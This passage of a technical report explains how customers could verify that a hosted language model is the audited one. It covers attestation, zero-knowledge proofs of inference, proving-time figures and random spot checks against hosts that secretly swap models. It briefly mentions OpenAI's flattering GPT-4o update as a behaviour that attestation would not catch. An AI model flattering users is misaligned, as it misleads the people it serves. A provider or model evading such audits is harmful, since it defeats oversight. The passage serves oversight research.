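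Finally, a correct attestation doesn't show that a model behaves well. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would have passed, because users received the version that OpenAI had tested. Anthropic's faulty word-selection code would also have passed once the company had approved the release containing it. Attestation could have helped more with Anthropic's routing fault. If the receipts had distinguished long-context servers from ordinary ones, customers could have counted how many of their requests went to the wrong kind.

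### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the customer rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that binds the operator to those weights without revealing them. The operator can then supply a proof with each answer that a model with those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole calculation.

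This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying the matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. Instead of multiplying them again, a checker can choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

The test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector. Such proofs use a finite number system in which each entry of $r$ can take $p$ values. If $C$ is wrong, the test passes with a probability of at most $1/p$, which is negligible with $p$ around $2^{255}$. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests of this kind for the matrix products, and look up values of functions such as exponentials in public tables. They combine the tests with commitments so that the checker never sees $A$, $B$ or $C$.

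*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to audits. The auditor first chooses what to measure, for example the model's average error on a text. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test sequences, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer returns the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

*NanoZK* (2026) covers the serving side. It proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work in parallel. The customer's software compares the weight commitment with the announced model's identity. If a developer used the same commitment in both the audit and production, the customer would have the link that Attestable Audits provides, without relying on a chip maker.

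The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. The table gives this time for one forward pass, in which the model processes a text once.

| Source | System and model | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* (2025), November | zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | 803 seconds | Not given |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), March | zkLLM, Llama 2 7B | 388.3 seconds | 2.36 seconds |
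| Liang and colleagues, October 2026 | zkLLMPoT, models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
| Liang and colleagues, October 2026 | zkLLMPoT, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

The latest figures are for a text of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations on artificial inputs, so they haven't timed one complete proof of a real model's answer. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model, but the developer does this only once per model version.

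*DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proofs. That seems too pessimistic, because it counts the commitment time at every token and assumes a separate proof for each. A language model of this type can calculate the probabilities for every position in a finished text in one pass, so a single proof could in principle cover a whole short answer.

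Even on that assumption, a customer with a billing dispute would wait more than two minutes for a proof of an answer that a GPU produces in seconds. Checking a random sample afterward is more practical. If a host secretly sends 10% of requests to another model and the company later demands proofs for 30 randomly chosen answers, the company has about a 96% chance of picking at least one answer from the other model. At 131 seconds each, the 30 proofs would take a little over an hour.

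This works only if the host serves the same version of the model that it uses for the proofs. Liang and colleagues convert the weights to integers because ordinary floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to prove. If the production server uses the original weights, an answer that the model really produced might fail the check, and a proved evaluation would apply to the converted copy rather than the model in production. The company would also have to fix or record the random choices used to select the model's words.

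*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers an alternative that requires less computation. The operator commits to every intermediate value of a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The customer can check them in about 12 milliseconds. But the customer examines only part of the calculation, and the 3.4-megabyte proof discloses the weights on that path. This disclosure does no harm to a company hosting open-weight models, but a developer with secret weights would have to limit how many proofs it issues.
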